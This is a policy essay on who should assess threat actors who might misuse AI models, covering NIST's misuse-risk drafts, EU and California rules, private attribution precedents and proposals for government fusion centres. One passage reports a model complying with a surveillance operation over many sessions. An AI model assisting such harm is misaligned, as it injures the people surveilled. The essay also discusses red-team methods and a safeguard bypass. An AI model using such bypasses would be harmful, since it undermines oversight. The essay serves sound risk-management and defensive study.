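# Can AI developers assess who might misuse their models? Threat-actor assessment as a task for companies and for governments

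## What developers are asked to find out about threat actors

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might deliberately use an AI model to cause harm. In AI risk management, assessing threat actors means judging which ones matter for a particular model, what they want, what they can do and how many there are. Since 2024, official guidance in the United States has asked AI developers to do this for their most capable models. Police forces and intelligence services have long done similar work on criminals, spies and terrorists, using informants, intercepts and case files that a software company does not have. It is an open question whether private companies can do this work at all, or whether it belongs wholly or partly to governments.

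Suppose a company is a month from releasing a model, and its tests show that the model finds security flaws in ordinary business software about as well as a trained specialist. Students will want it for coursework. An extortion gang could use it to get into hospital networks faster than it does now. A foreign intelligence service could use it too, but may gain little because it already employs people with the same skill. A terrorist group might badly want the capability but have nobody who could exploit the flaws it found. The company must decide how strict its filters should be, whether to check customers' identities and whether to let anyone download the model. To decide sensibly, it needs some idea of which of these users to expect, and how many.

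### The parts of an assessment

Developers are asked to assess five things about threat actors: intent, capability, resources, opportunity and number. Intent covers what an actor wants and how far they would go to get it; many people with a grievance would never kill for it. Capability means skill, including the practical skill that comes only from repeated practice. Resources are money, time, premises, materials and helpers. Opportunity is access, both to a target and to the model. An actor may open an ordinary account, get round a ban, steal the model's parameters or, if the model is open-weight (its parameters are available to anyone), download them. The number of such actors is probably the hardest to learn, because they are hiding.

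Testing what a model can do is separate from assessing who might misuse it. Testers give the model problems, or give volunteers access to it, and measure the results. Two competent laboratories running the same test should get about the same answer, and neither needs to know anything about terrorists. Some of these tests measure uplift, which is how much a model improves an actor's chance, speed or scale of causing harm. Uplift depends on the actor, because a novice may gain a great deal from a model that adds nothing to what an expert knows. Whoever designs the test therefore has to choose whose uplift to measure, and that choice is a first step in assessing threat actors.

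Developers also need to know about threat actors to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. If an extortion gang can already buy working attack tools from other criminals, the developer should compare the model with those tools, which requires knowing what the gang can buy.

### What NIST asks for

The most detailed official description of the task is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), a voluntary draft guideline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. NIST's AI Safety Institute published this second draft in January 2025. It covers "dual-use foundation models", roughly, large general-purpose models that could do serious damage if misused. NIST assumes that misuse risk comes not only from the model but also from other sources,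 including "malicious actors' motivations, resources, and constraints".

Under Practice 1.2, a developer draws up threat profiles before training begins. Each profile describes one misuse route, and NIST asks that it cover the actor or actors, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the model's relevance to each task, and the resulting harm. The chain matters because a model often helps with only some of the tasks. In the example above, a model that only finds software flaws leaves the gang most of the work of getting from a flaw to a hospital's payment. One capability can also call for several profiles. NIST's example is the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use in different ways. Developers should draw on "real data, case studies, or expert opinions", record why they think the list of profiles covers enough ground,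 and plan for additions.

The model does not exist yet at this stage, so the developer works from a forecast. In Practice 1.1, NIST advises developers to base the forecast on similar models already in use, which it calls proxy models, and to collect information on how often people misuse them. A threat profile therefore relies on guesses about both the future model and the people who will want it.

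Practice 1.3 asks developers to assess the risk in each profile by estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. One of its eight recommendations raises the question of who can do this work. In it, NIST tells developers to consider "malicious actors' potential motivations, willingness, and capacity to enact harm", along with "the number of malicious actors that may exist". The main text gives no method for estimating willingness or counting actors, and it doesn't say where a company would get the figures, beyond a general preference for evidence from models already in use. The neighbouring recommendations are easier to act on, since a developer can find out what rival tools do or which materials the law controls. NIST also suggests keeping a comparison of past risk predictions with what proxy models did in the world. This is good practice, though for rare catastrophes there may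 be nothing to compare for many years.

Once the model exists, the developer uses its picture of the threat actor again to test the safeguards. A red team plays the attacker, in this case by trying to get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Under Practice 4.2, the developer compares the team's "expertise, resources, and time available to those of a relevant threat actor" and tries to make up any shortfall, for instance by giving the team deeper access or splitting a hard task into parts. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could. NIST also asks developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited interface to the model's parameters, and to find the lowest level at which the team succeeds.

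What a red-team exercise shows therefore depends on which actor the developer is worried about. If a small team tries for two weeks and fails, that is reassuring about a bored teenager but weak evidence about a state agency with a year to work. The same holds for uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. In an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST notes that the participants' expertise and time limit should match the threat actor's. It also recommends looking closely at the highest performers, because a few people can gain a lot even when the average gain is modest.

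The choice of safeguards also depends on the threat assessment. NIST suggests in the same appendix that basic access restrictions and user verification can keep out unsophisticated actors, and that a developer may not need the strongest protection for its model's parameters unless its assessment identifies sophisticated actors with large resources. A company that wrongly rules out states as a threat will spend too little on security, while one that overestimates the threat from states will pay for defences it does not need and may put honest customers through unnecessary checks.

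The appendix also contains the draft's most concrete descriptions of actors. NIST separates states, which often have teams of scientists and specialised facilities, from all other actors, for whom it offers three illustrative profiles: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with malice but little expertise. A developer can then rate each on scientific experience, available time, ability to get materials, and skill with AI models. Real groups are harder to rate this way than imaginary ones, and the ratings do not cover how many such groups exist.

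In a further appendix, on cyber misuse, NIST concedes that organisations "often cannot predict how each individual threat actor might misuse a model", because there are so many and they differ so much. It recommends grouping them by categories that cybersecurity defenders have already developed. The main division is between hackers who work for states and criminals who work for money, and each group divides further by sophistication and by goal, such as espionage or sabotage. The developer then asks whether a model would let existing actors run more attacks with the same staff or succeed at harder ones, and whether it would enable attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

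A company that counted today's capable hackers would miss the people who become capable by using its model. A model can also change people's willingness to attack. NIST lists "motivational barriers" among the things that hold back chemical and biological attacks, including how difficult the work looks from outside. It notes that a model's help could make a complex process seem more manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. Because releasing a model can change both the number of threat actors and their willingness to attack, a company can't simply look up either one beforehand.

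### What NIST concedes, and the part it gives to government

NIST's draft opens with a list of seven challenges, two of which bear directly on threat actors. One is that organisations "may not have the capacity to accurately simulate" a malicious actor's resources, time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and a realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. The other is that information about some risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, "may be closely guarded", and developers may lack both the expertise to assess those risks and access to people who have it.

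A company that lacks virologists can hire them or pay a consultancy. Money is less help in finding out which groups have recently tried to obtain a pathogen, because the people most likely to know are government officials, who may not be allowed to share the information. NIST treats both problems as a shortage of expertise, but only the second is a reason for governments, rather than companies, to do the assessment.

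NIST suggests that developers working on their own study historical incidents and convene panels of experts, for example by the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The panel should include experts in security as well as in the science. But NIST also lists the shortage of historical data on chemical and biological attacks among the obstacles, and a panel working from the same few cases may agree and still be wrong. Detailed chemical and biological profiles are mainly for models that may extend what malicious actors can do. For other models, a comparison with proxy models will usually be enough.

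In the draft's main text, the role of government agencies is to "coordinate national security efforts to understand sensitive misuse risks in classified settings", to spread information about misuse and to enforce the law. NIST gives them a much larger role in the chemical and biological appendix, where it credits federal, state and local bodies with "unique insights, expertise, and access to sensitive information regarding threat actors". Under the division of labour it sketches there, developers evaluate what the model can do and which barriers it lowers. US government entities "can provide organizations with appropriate threat profiles for evaluation purposes", and can add their own view of how likely misuse attempts are.

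This fits poorly with Practices 1.2 and 1.3, which leave the same judgements to the developer. NIST doesn't name an agency to write the profiles or explain how a company would read them if they were classified and its staff had no security clearances, the official permissions to see such information. The offer also uses the word "can", which doesn't commit the government to providing a profile. A developer that doesn't get one still has to rely on its own best guess under Practice 1.3.

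Secrecy also limits how much developers can help one another. NIST encourages them to share threat profiles so that each company does not have to start from scratch, but warns that detailed chemical and biological profiles may be suitable only for a small group of readers. The companies with the least in-house knowledge may well be outside that group.

### From the July 2024 draft to the present

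The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) already called for threat profiles and an estimate of how often threat actors might attempt misuse, or the probability that they would. In some respects it was stricter than the second draft. Developers were to set a risk threshold for each threat profile and rely on red teams of outside experts independent of the company. In the second draft, NIST replaced the thresholds with an exercise that matches expected capabilities to safeguards, and made independence one of several factors in choosing a red team.

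The 2025 draft describes the actor more fully than the 2024 draft. It covers motivation, willingness, capacity and number, where the earlier draft had only an estimate of attempts. The chain of tasks in the threat profile is also new, as is the glossary entry for "threat profile". The 2024 draft mentioned government agencies among the parties that "are not the focus of this document", and the 2025 draft added the idea that they might supply threat profiles. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the second draft, more than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society commented on the first. The notice also highlights the new appendices, a clearer emphasis on marginal risk, and changes to make the guideline useful to developers of open models.

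NIST has not published a final version since comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. In December 2025 Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in an online tracker of digital regulation, still gave the status as "processing consultation". A year later, the centre's news list at NIST showed the second draft but no final version or withdrawal. The draft has also lost part of its legal basis, because NIST wrote it partly to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft came out.

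The institute that wrote it has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its work since then. Its current name is the title of its official mandate, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) that the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Under the mandate, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and coordinates with other parts of government, including the intelligence agencies. Its listed tasks do not include supplying threat profiles to developers. Its newest guidance, NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating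 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure models' effects on people. The centre opened the draft to public comment until 22 February 2027.

### Binding and signed texts

Companies don't have to follow an unfinished voluntary guideline. They are accountable for obeying the law and keeping the commitments they have signed, but these require them to find out less about threat actors.

In the European Union, the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories undertake to develop scenarios of how each systemic risk might come about and then "estimate the probability and severity of harm". An appendix gives a long list of sources of systemic risk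 to take into account, including the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors to misuse the model", which is close to NIST's wording. The Code is more explicit about theft of the model than about misuse by customers, because each signatory must set a security goal that "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against".

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers (annual revenues above $500 million) to publish a "frontier AI framework". This is the statute's term for a frontier safety policy, a developer's rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework must describe the developer's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". This requirement does not mention threat actors.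 The definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, whoever receives the help. It excludes information that is already public in much the same form, which is a rough test of marginal risk. The framework could still end up covering threat actors, because it must also describe how the developer incorporates national standards, and a finished AI 800-1 would be an obvious candidate.

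Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to "assess the risks posed by their frontier models or systems across the AI lifecycle", and to consider how well their safeguards reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse". To foresee misuse, a company presumably needs some idea of who the misusers might be, but the commitments don't require it to describe them. The commitments name home governments as possible evaluators of models and as a source of advice on which risks are intolerable.

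A company could thus meet its Californian duty and keep its Seoul promise by carefully describing what its model can do, while saying almost nothing about who would use it. In Europe it has to go somewhat further. Of these texts, only the NIST draft describes the work of assessing threat actors in any detail, and it expresses doubt that developers could do all of it.

### Who should do the work

There are roughly three views about how to close that gap. Some people would leave the assessment to developers, who know their models best and can monitor their own users. Others want governments to provide it, because police and intelligence agencies hold much of what is known about dangerous people. A third group wants everyone to work from fixed descriptions of attackers, much as a nuclear plant prepares for an officially specified intruder (its "design basis threat"), so that no company has to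 estimate which attackers actually exist.

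## The case for leaving the assessment to developers

Most of the people who would leave threat-actor assessment to developers are developers themselves. On this view, the company that makes a model should judge who might misuse it, with government as one of several sources of information. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ investigators who look for dangerous users, and both publish some of what they find. Neither company asks governments to stay out of the work, and Anthropic passes some of its findings to the authorities.

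### What a developer can see

A developer can test its model with the safeguards off and watch how customers use the versions already on sale, and hardly anyone else can do both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, combines three questions in its account of misuse threat modelling: what the system can do, what an actor would do with it, and what kinds of actor might be involved. The answers affect one another. If tests show that a model writes persuasive messages in dozens of languages, the developer has reason to look for fraud gangs among its users. If it finds them and they mostly want help building fake payment sites, it should test that skill next. An agency with only the test results or only the usage data would have to keep asking for the other.

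Developers also see a stage of threat actors' work that other companies miss. Nimmo and Flossman, two OpenAI investigators quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, wrote that threat actors mostly use models after acquiring basics such as email accounts but before releasing finished posts or malware. Email providers see the earlier stage, and social networks see the later one. In between, an actor may tell a chatbot what they are trying to build. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) applies the argument to conventional weapons. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but the company wrote that a model provider can identify this activity itself.

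In March 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, accepted in its comments on NIST's second draft that accurate threat profiles might require sensitive information that a developer could not safely share with outsiders. That is a reason to have in-house experts write the profiles. But CDT also wanted limits on how closely developers watch their customers. It argued that looking for misuse does not justify reading conversations indiscriminately, and it recommended techniques that show the developer only anonymised, aggregated prompts. These techniques protect ordinary users but take away some of the developer's advantage, because the developer could see that requests for phishing pages had doubled but not who sent them.

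### Who answers for the release

The developer decides whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards. If a government agency wrote the threat assessment, the company and the agency could blame each other after an attack. The company would point out that it had prepared for every actor on the official list, and the agency would point out that it had never approved the release. If the developer makes both the assessment and the release decision, it is clear who is at fault.

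Experts seem to agree that general-purpose AI developers bear the main responsibility for the risk of dangerous capabilities. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, a Delphi panel gave these developers a mean responsibility score of 4.9 for that risk, which the study labels "Primary". Companies that supply AI infrastructure scored 3.2, or "Moderate". However, the study also found that only four of the 13 general-purpose developers among the 100 largest companies (31 per cent) acknowledged the risk.

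A company can be responsible for a decision without producing every fact behind it. A builder is responsible for putting houses on a flood plain, but uses the government's flood maps. A defender of the developers' role could reply that a flood map covers a fixed piece of land, whereas the danger from a given gang depends on the model. The defender would add that someone at the company still has to work out what an official warning means for its product. This is a good reason for the company to make the final judgement, but a weaker reason for it to do all the research.

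### Acting within hours

Criminals with AI tools can move fast. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A developer that notices can ban the accounts at once and adjust its filters soon after, without asking anyone's permission. But developers don't always notice. In the same group of cases, an attacker used one customer's stolen key for roughly three weeks.

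Governments have reasons to be slower than companies at attribution, the judgement of who is behind an account or an operation. According to *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks* (Romanosky, 2017), private firms can combine many kinds of information quickly and face fewer restrictions, such as classification. A government needs very high confidence before it accuses another state, and must consider escalation and any ongoing negotiations. In June 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, but the US government did not officially do so until October.

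Romanosky also warned that private firms do not bear the potentially grave consequences of a public accusation. This matters less when a developer bans an account than when it names a state. If a developer bans an innocent customer, it can apologise and restore the account. When it is only deciding whom to serve, a developer can therefore act on weaker evidence than a government would need to impose sanctions.

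### Learning by doing, and the precedent of Mandiant

Developers that have to assess threat actors will presumably hire good investigators, even if most lack them now, and those investigators will improve with practice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that every operation the company disrupts gives it "a better understanding" of how threat actors try to abuse its models. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned over a year for cyber misuse, and used the results to update its automated classifiers for detecting high-risk users.

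Private cybersecurity firms have a longer record. They sell threat intelligence, meaning information about real threat actors, and some now do work that once looked like a job for spies. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2019) dates the start of private accusations against states to February 2013, when the security firm Mandiant publicly named a Chinese military unit. *A look at Mandiant, allegations on China hacking* (Flaherty, 2013) reports that Kevin Mandia, a retired US Air Force officer, started the firm in 2004 to investigate computer crimes.

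In 2010 Mandiant wrote that the Chinese government might be authorising the intrusions it saw, but that there was "no way to determine the extent of its involvement". After many more investigations, Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) attributed thefts from 141 organisations to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's name for skilled intruders who stay in a network for months or years.) China denied the claim.

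The investigators began by collecting traces of the intruders, such as internet addresses, file names and pieces of code, from each victim that had called them in. They then looked for other intrusions with matching traces and gave rarer matches more weight. A hacking tool that anyone could download proved almost nothing, while a custom-built back door was much stronger evidence, though still not enough by itself. Once they had grouped the intrusions, they looked for the people behind them. In over 97 per cent of the 1,905 times they observed the intruders logging in to their own attack network, the connection came from a Shanghai address and a computer set to simplified Chinese. Finally, they compared the group with public information about Unit 61398, including its location, its mission and its recruitment of English speakers.

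This produced answers to most of the questions NIST now asks about threat actors. Mandiant could say what the group wanted (intellectual property, much of it from industries that China had marked as strategic) and what skills and resources it had. It estimated from the size of the attack network that the group had at least dozens of operators and perhaps hundreds, and from the unit's 12-storey building that the unit had a staff of hundreds or thousands. The firm said it had relied only on unclassified information.

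Joe Stewart of Dell SecureWorks, who tracked many of the same groups, questioned the last step. He accepted that the circumstantial case was strong, but told The Christian Science Monitor (*Massive cyberattacks from China?*) that he had seen no hard proof that the hackers worked in that building. It is also unclear how independently Mandiant worked. Eichensehr cites a report by the journalist Shane Harris that Mandiant used information the US government gave it. That information may have been unclassified, so this need not contradict Mandiant's statement, but it makes Mandiant's report weaker evidence of what a company can do alone.

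US officials have welcomed private companies' help in identifying hackers. MPR News' *Private US firms take major role vs. cyberattacks* (2013) explained that the Obama administration wanted evidence of Chinese hacking that it could use in talks without exposing its own investigations. In 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter credited private researchers with improving attribution. Defense One's *Private Companies Shouldn’t Be The Ones Crying ‘State-Sponsored Hack!’* (2016) quotes his speech but warns against relying on companies alone. Having several accusers can also cause confusion. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, credible companies disputed the official attribution for weeks, which undermined efforts to hold North Korea accountable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

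### How AI developers copied the model

AI developers have hired from this field and adopted its practices. OpenAI has an intelligence and investigations team of analysts, investigators and security engineers. Its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, previously tracked covert propaganda at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which he co-founded, then at the research firm Graphika and at Meta. In OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), a public conversation, he recalled that he had trained in medieval literature and had to learn from scratch how social media bots worked. So people can acquire the expertise outside a spy agency, although Nimmo spent about a decade acquiring it before OpenAI hired him.

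Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team gives groups numbered labels such as GTG-20006 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"), much as Mandiant did with APT1. It publishes technical clues that other defenders can search for, and sometimes says how confident it is in an attribution. It also builds on what others know, as when it linked GTG-20006 to Russian espionage and noted that this view fitted public reporting on a known hacking group.

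Mandiant's precedent makes it plausible that AI companies can learn to track threat actors, but it doesn't show that a legal duty would make them good at it. Mandiant built its skills because breached companies paid for them, whereas a developer under a duty to assess might do the minimum. Mandiant also worked backwards from nearly 150 victims over seven years, while a developer deciding whether to release a model has to anticipate attacks.

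Mandiant estimated the size of the group partly from the volume of its activity. That method may be less reliable now that attackers use AI, because Anthropic has since found individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

### The conflict of interest

Mandiant gained from finding dangerous hackers because publicity about them brought in business. An AI developer that sells access to its models has nearly the opposite incentive. If it concludes that many dangerous people want its model, it may have to delay the release, turn customers away or spend more on safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity action plan describes the company's responsibility as including clear rules, strong safety practices and "broad access". OpenAI may sincerely want all three, but each dangerous user it finds is a reason to narrow access.

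Outsiders usually can't tell whether a reassuring finding is right. When Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, the safeguards may be working, or its investigators may have missed something. The company chooses which cases to publish, though it does include unflattering ones, such as a surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

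Self-interest can also lead a company to emphasise certain threats. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that spread complaints about the effect of AI data centres on electricity bills, and a related network that attacked OpenAI itself. The finding may still be true, and OpenAI acknowledged that the posts had attracted little attention. But OpenAI needs data centres, so the finding suited it, which is a good reason for someone else to check it.

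Some of that checking can start inside the company. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, or using outside partners, mainly to avoid shared blind spots. CDT went further and urged NIST to discourage developers from relying exclusively on in-house experts, because employees have a strong interest in the outcome. It wanted independent experts to help write the threat profiles as well as test the model, with protections for sensitive information. It also wanted these experts to include social scientists, since they are better placed than engineers to find out how rogue actors behave. In an earlier joint comment, CDT and the research institute Data & Society also wanted developers to consult public health experts and advocacy groups.

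Outside audits would go further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors examine risks for which a company's "action or inaction can be directly linked to harmful outcomes", including intentional misuse. An auditor with access to the company's records could check whether its investigators had ignored warning signs, or whether managers had softened a conclusion before a launch. This would address much of the worry about bias but do little to fill gaps in the company's knowledge, because an auditor who reads the same records knows no more than the company about terrorists who have never opened an account.

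Rival companies already provide a little outside checking. Eichensehr points out that in cybersecurity, companies have reasons to confirm or debunk one another's attributions. Nimmo told OpenAI's audience about a similar case in AI, in which OpenAI banned an influence operation and, some months later, Anthropic published a report on what he identified as the same operation, which Anthropic had caught on its own service. Such overlaps depend on luck, though, because neither company can search the other's accounts.

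Developers could also publish risk reports that set out their evidence and reasoning, but a detailed account of which threat actors worry them, and how they would catch them, would help those actors. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) addresses a similar problem with reporting on employees who might steal or misuse a company's internal models, and proposes giving the sensitive evidence mainly to regulators in confidence rather than including it in the public summary. The same arrangement could work for assessments of outside threat actors. It would leave the developer in charge of the assessment, but the regulator would need staff who know enough about threat actors to notice when a company has underestimated them.

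## The case for governments supplying the assessment

Those who favor giving threat-actor assessment to governments believe that officials know more than companies do about the most dangerous attackers. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) called for the US government to be "formally responsible for authoritatively evaluating" what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models. Some people from industry share this view, including Eric Schmidt, one of the paper's four authors, who used to run Google.

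### What a state can find out

Intelligence agencies have informants, intercepted communications, and satellites that can photograph laboratories. Police officers can get a warrant to search a house or make a phone company hand over records. A developer sees what someone types into its model but has no way to learn that the same person bought laboratory equipment last month under another name.

Some attackers never use a commercial model. Zelikow and colleagues pointed out that a hostile state could train its own model on military or criminal data, which would leave no trace in any company's logs. They thought companies were badly placed to study this danger, because the work is unlikely to make money and companies lack the classified information it requires. They wanted governments to oversee the building and testing of deliberately harmful models, partly to learn what signs such work produces,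 so that intelligence agencies would know what to look for abroad.

A government can also compare reports from different companies. If a user banned by one developer opens an account with another, an agency that received reports from both might connect the two accounts. Developers could pool their reports without a government, but competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law.

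Finally, a government can give its assessment legal force. Once a state puts a group on its terrorist list, banks have to freeze the group's money, and helping the group can be a crime. A developer can do little more than close the group's accounts. In a democracy, people can also challenge the government's list in court and vote out the politicians responsible for it, which gives the list a legitimacy that a company's list lacks.

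*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that AI companies' incentives make them "not the right actors" to account for effects on infrastructure, diplomacy and economic security that reach far beyond a company's own interests. But the report also gave a good reason to doubt governments. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that the US government already had the intelligence it needed to anticipate them, but that its agencies had not put the pieces together. If agencies don't share what they learn even with one another, their secret sources are of little use to a developer.

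### Attackers whose abilities are secret

The argument from secrecy is strongest when the attacker is a state. Barnett and Thiergart made it in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, written in December 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risk from AI.

Like NIST, they held that a misuse test is reassuring only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. The testers' skill can greatly affect the result. In one published cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the software flaws of one common type. When a different team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

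Barnett and Thiergart thought that a company's testers could probably outperform amateurs but might not match a national agency with a large budget and its own specialists. The testers can't measure any gap without knowing the most that such an agency can do. That information is classified, and public sources support only limited guesses. The company therefore can't put an upper limit on the attacker's ability, so it can't tell whether its tests were hard enough.

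NIST suggests deeper access for testers as a remedy. Barnett and Thiergart accepted that this can help, but only while the model's parameters stay secret, and they cited experts who believed a determined state could steal them. They also thought states might not bother with models that were no better than their own staff, unless the models made attacks much cheaper or possible on a new scale. That became less reassuring in 2026, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

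The argument concerns states and has little bearing on lone actors or small extremist groups, whose abilities are not state secrets in the same way. Classified estimates can also be wrong. American officials know what their own hackers can do, which is a fair guide to the abilities of the best foreign services, but they have to infer the rest from spying. A developer needs to know how capable an attacker to prepare for, and a government could tell it that in a page or two without showing it the evidence. The argument therefore supports a channel between governments and companies more than it supports taking the whole assessment away from companies.

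### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such a channel. Rebecca Hersman once directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction for the Pentagon, and now works at GovAI, a research organisation. She wrote it in July 2026, a month after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic disputed the decision and said officials were reacting to a narrow method of bypassing its safeguards. In Hersman's view, the two sides had no shared set of facts and improvised the rules.

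She expects the next such dispute to be about biology, and to be harder. Companies and agencies already warn one another about cyberattacks, which are common. Biological cases are rare, much of the relevant intelligence is highly secret, and government and industry have no established way to share it.

Under her plan, companies would send the centre patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and the model's answers to them, findings about what their models can do, and evidence that foreign actors had targeted or misused them, but would withhold identifiable user logs and proprietary information. They could also ask the centre whether publishing particular research would be dangerous. The government would send intelligence on how hostile actors try to acquire and use dangerous capabilities. Analysts would combine the companies' information with this intelligence to produce risk assessments,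 which developers could use to decide how strict their safeguards should be and to design classifiers (automated filters) that catch dangerous requests. The centre would also run classified tests of models and pass on warnings in a crisis.

Most people at an AI company could never read the underlying intelligence. Hersman expects clearances for private-sector staff to remain slow and to go only to US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. She proposes a small core of cleared experts, with one-time briefings for others who need to know a particular secret. For wider use, the centre would produce "tear line" reports, which put a less sensitive version of the findings below a line so that it can go to people without the higher clearance. An engineer might learn that a certain type of group has started looking for a certain type of help, but not how anyone found out. Hersman also wants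 secrets to move to a lower classification on a timetable.

The engineer would get a conclusion without the evidence, which is probably enough to tighten a filter. But if the company thought the warning was exaggerated, only its few cleared employees could dispute it, and they could not explain their reasons to most of their colleagues.

Companies also have reason to worry about how the government might use their information. Export-control laws restrict the sharing of some weapons-related findings, and a company that passes them on improperly can face civil penalties or prosecution, so its safest course is to say nothing. Egan and colleagues mention a report that one leading developer received legal advice not to work with the government on assessments of CBRN and explosives risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Hersman wants firewalls to keep shared threat data out of punitive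 regulation and law enforcement, and she would separate the centre from domestic policing and foreign intelligence collection. She would also give companies that took part in good faith some protection from liability.

Hersman models this protection on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share data on cyber threats. Congress let that Act lapse at the end of September 2025, which makes it a less encouraging precedent. She concedes that the export-control problem may also need new legislation.

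Hersman's privacy safeguards would limit what the centre could learn. Without user identities, analysts could not check whether someone asking about pathogens was already under investigation, or whether one person was using three companies' models. They would learn about types of actor and their methods, which is what a threat profile needs, but not much about individuals. If a pattern looked like preparation for an attack, someone would have to ask the company for the user's name. That is a job for the police, and Hersman doesn't explain how the case would reach them through the firewall.

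### Rival proposals

Three think tanks agree with Hersman that governments and AI companies should exchange more information, but they disagree about which body should handle it and who needs it most.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, would rely mostly on existing organisations. In 2025 it proposed a larger role for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a government programme launched in 2021, and for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies that could act as a point of contact for security agencies. A more ambitious option is an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI, a membership body of the kind many industries already use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. CSET accepts that agencies can't share some intelligence without exposing its source. For chemical and biological risks, it wants government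 scientists to test models using classified data, much as the National Nuclear Security Administration already assesses Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, so that the company can receive a result while the data stays inside the government.

This would be cheaper than a new centre and quicker to arrange. But a test result describes only the model, so the company would still have to work out who might want to use it. Hersman also thinks existing bodies lack the legal powers, secure computer systems and highly cleared staff needed to share the most sensitive intelligence.

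*After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a plan closer to Hersman's. It would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, the "federal fusion point" for information on AI risk. CAISI would contribute what it learns from companies and outside testers. The intelligence office would then send warnings to industry and to other federal agencies, especially those that defend computer networks and need to fix flaws before attackers use them. This hub would sit inside the government, whereas Hersman wants companies to share in governing hers because she doubts that information would otherwise keep flowing in both directions.

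The CNAS plan mainly aims to fill gaps in what officials know. Egan and colleagues propose making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and improving the flow of information from developers to the government. Sharing would remain voluntary at first, but officials would prepare a plan to make it compulsory if companies stopped cooperating. One possible tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that allowed the president to order assessments of an industry and subpoena information from companies. The government carried out 17 such assessments between 2018 and 2024, but the power had expired by the time CNAS published its report. CNAS also wanted AI companies to join the AI-ISAC that the Trump administration had told the Department of Homeland Security to set up.

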